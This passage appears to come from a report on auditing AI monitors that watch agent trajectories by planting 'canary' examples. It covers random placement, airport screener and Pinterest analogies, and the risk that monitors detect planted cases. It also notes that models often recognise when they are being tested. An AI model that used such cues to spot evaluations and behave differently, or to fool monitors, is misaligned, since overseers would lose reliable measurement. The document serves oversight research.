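Pinterest uses both kinds of check on a model that identifies posts that break the company's rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The company sends a random sample of the model's daily cases to people and periodically retests the model on examples that experts have labelled. It also updates those examples because its policies and the posts change. An operator of monitors would likewise have to update its test trajectories as agents take on new kinds of work.

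### When to plant them

If canaries follow a regular schedule, such as exactly one bad canary in every block of 20, the monitor learns to expect a quota, as with the fixed batches described earlier. Its measured hit rate would then depend partly on knowing the schedule, and it would be more likely to miss real misconduct just after a canary.

Li's anchors come at exactly every fifth position, which is harmless when the judge scores them in separate calls. Within a session, the software should instead give each position an independent 5% chance of holding a canary, so that the positions of earlier canaries don't help the monitor predict later ones.

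This method makes the number of canaries vary. A session of 200 trajectories has ten on average, but anywhere from 4 to 16 would be normal, and about 36% of stretches of 20 trajectories have none. An operator who wants equal numbers of early and late canaries should balance them across many sessions, because balancing each session separately would reintroduce the quota.

### Can a monitor recognise a canary?

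Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, the researchers found that 34% showed either a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario. In earlier interviews, four of nine screeners had complained of unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

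Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats. If they caught some because the images looked wrong, the figure overstates how well they would do with real weapons. The researchers also warn that screeners might start looking for faults in the images instead of for weapons.

Synthetic attacks could have similar faults. The harmful action might be unrelated to the agent's task, or the files might have suspiciously tidy names. Where the action is planted probably matters too. Among projected threats, 65% of those on loose items in a tray had a fault or an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% of those in bags. By analogy, a harmful action may stand out less in a long, busy trajectory than in a short one. But busy trajectories may also be harder to judge, so the canaries would have to match real cases in difficulty as well as appearance.

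When tested on their own conduct, current models often say that they are probably being tested, so a monitor may well suspect that a planted trajectory isn't real. It might then flag the trajectory because it looks artificial, which would inflate the hit rate, or pass it because nobody was harmed, which would lower the hit rate. The monitor's ability to recognise planted trajectories could also change within a session, especially if feedback reveals which ones were planted. The hit rate might then rise only because the monitor had learned what planted trajectories look like.

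Clean canaries can partly check whether a monitor is reacting to artificial features of the planted trajectories. If the operator makes each one from the same material as a bad canary, leaving out only the misconduct, both should have the same artificial features. A monitor that flags clean canaries more often than ordinary clean trajectories of similar difficulty is probably reacting to those features. The operator can also ask a separate model to pick out the canaries from a mixture of planted and real trajectories. If that model does better than chance, the monitor may be able to recognise them too.
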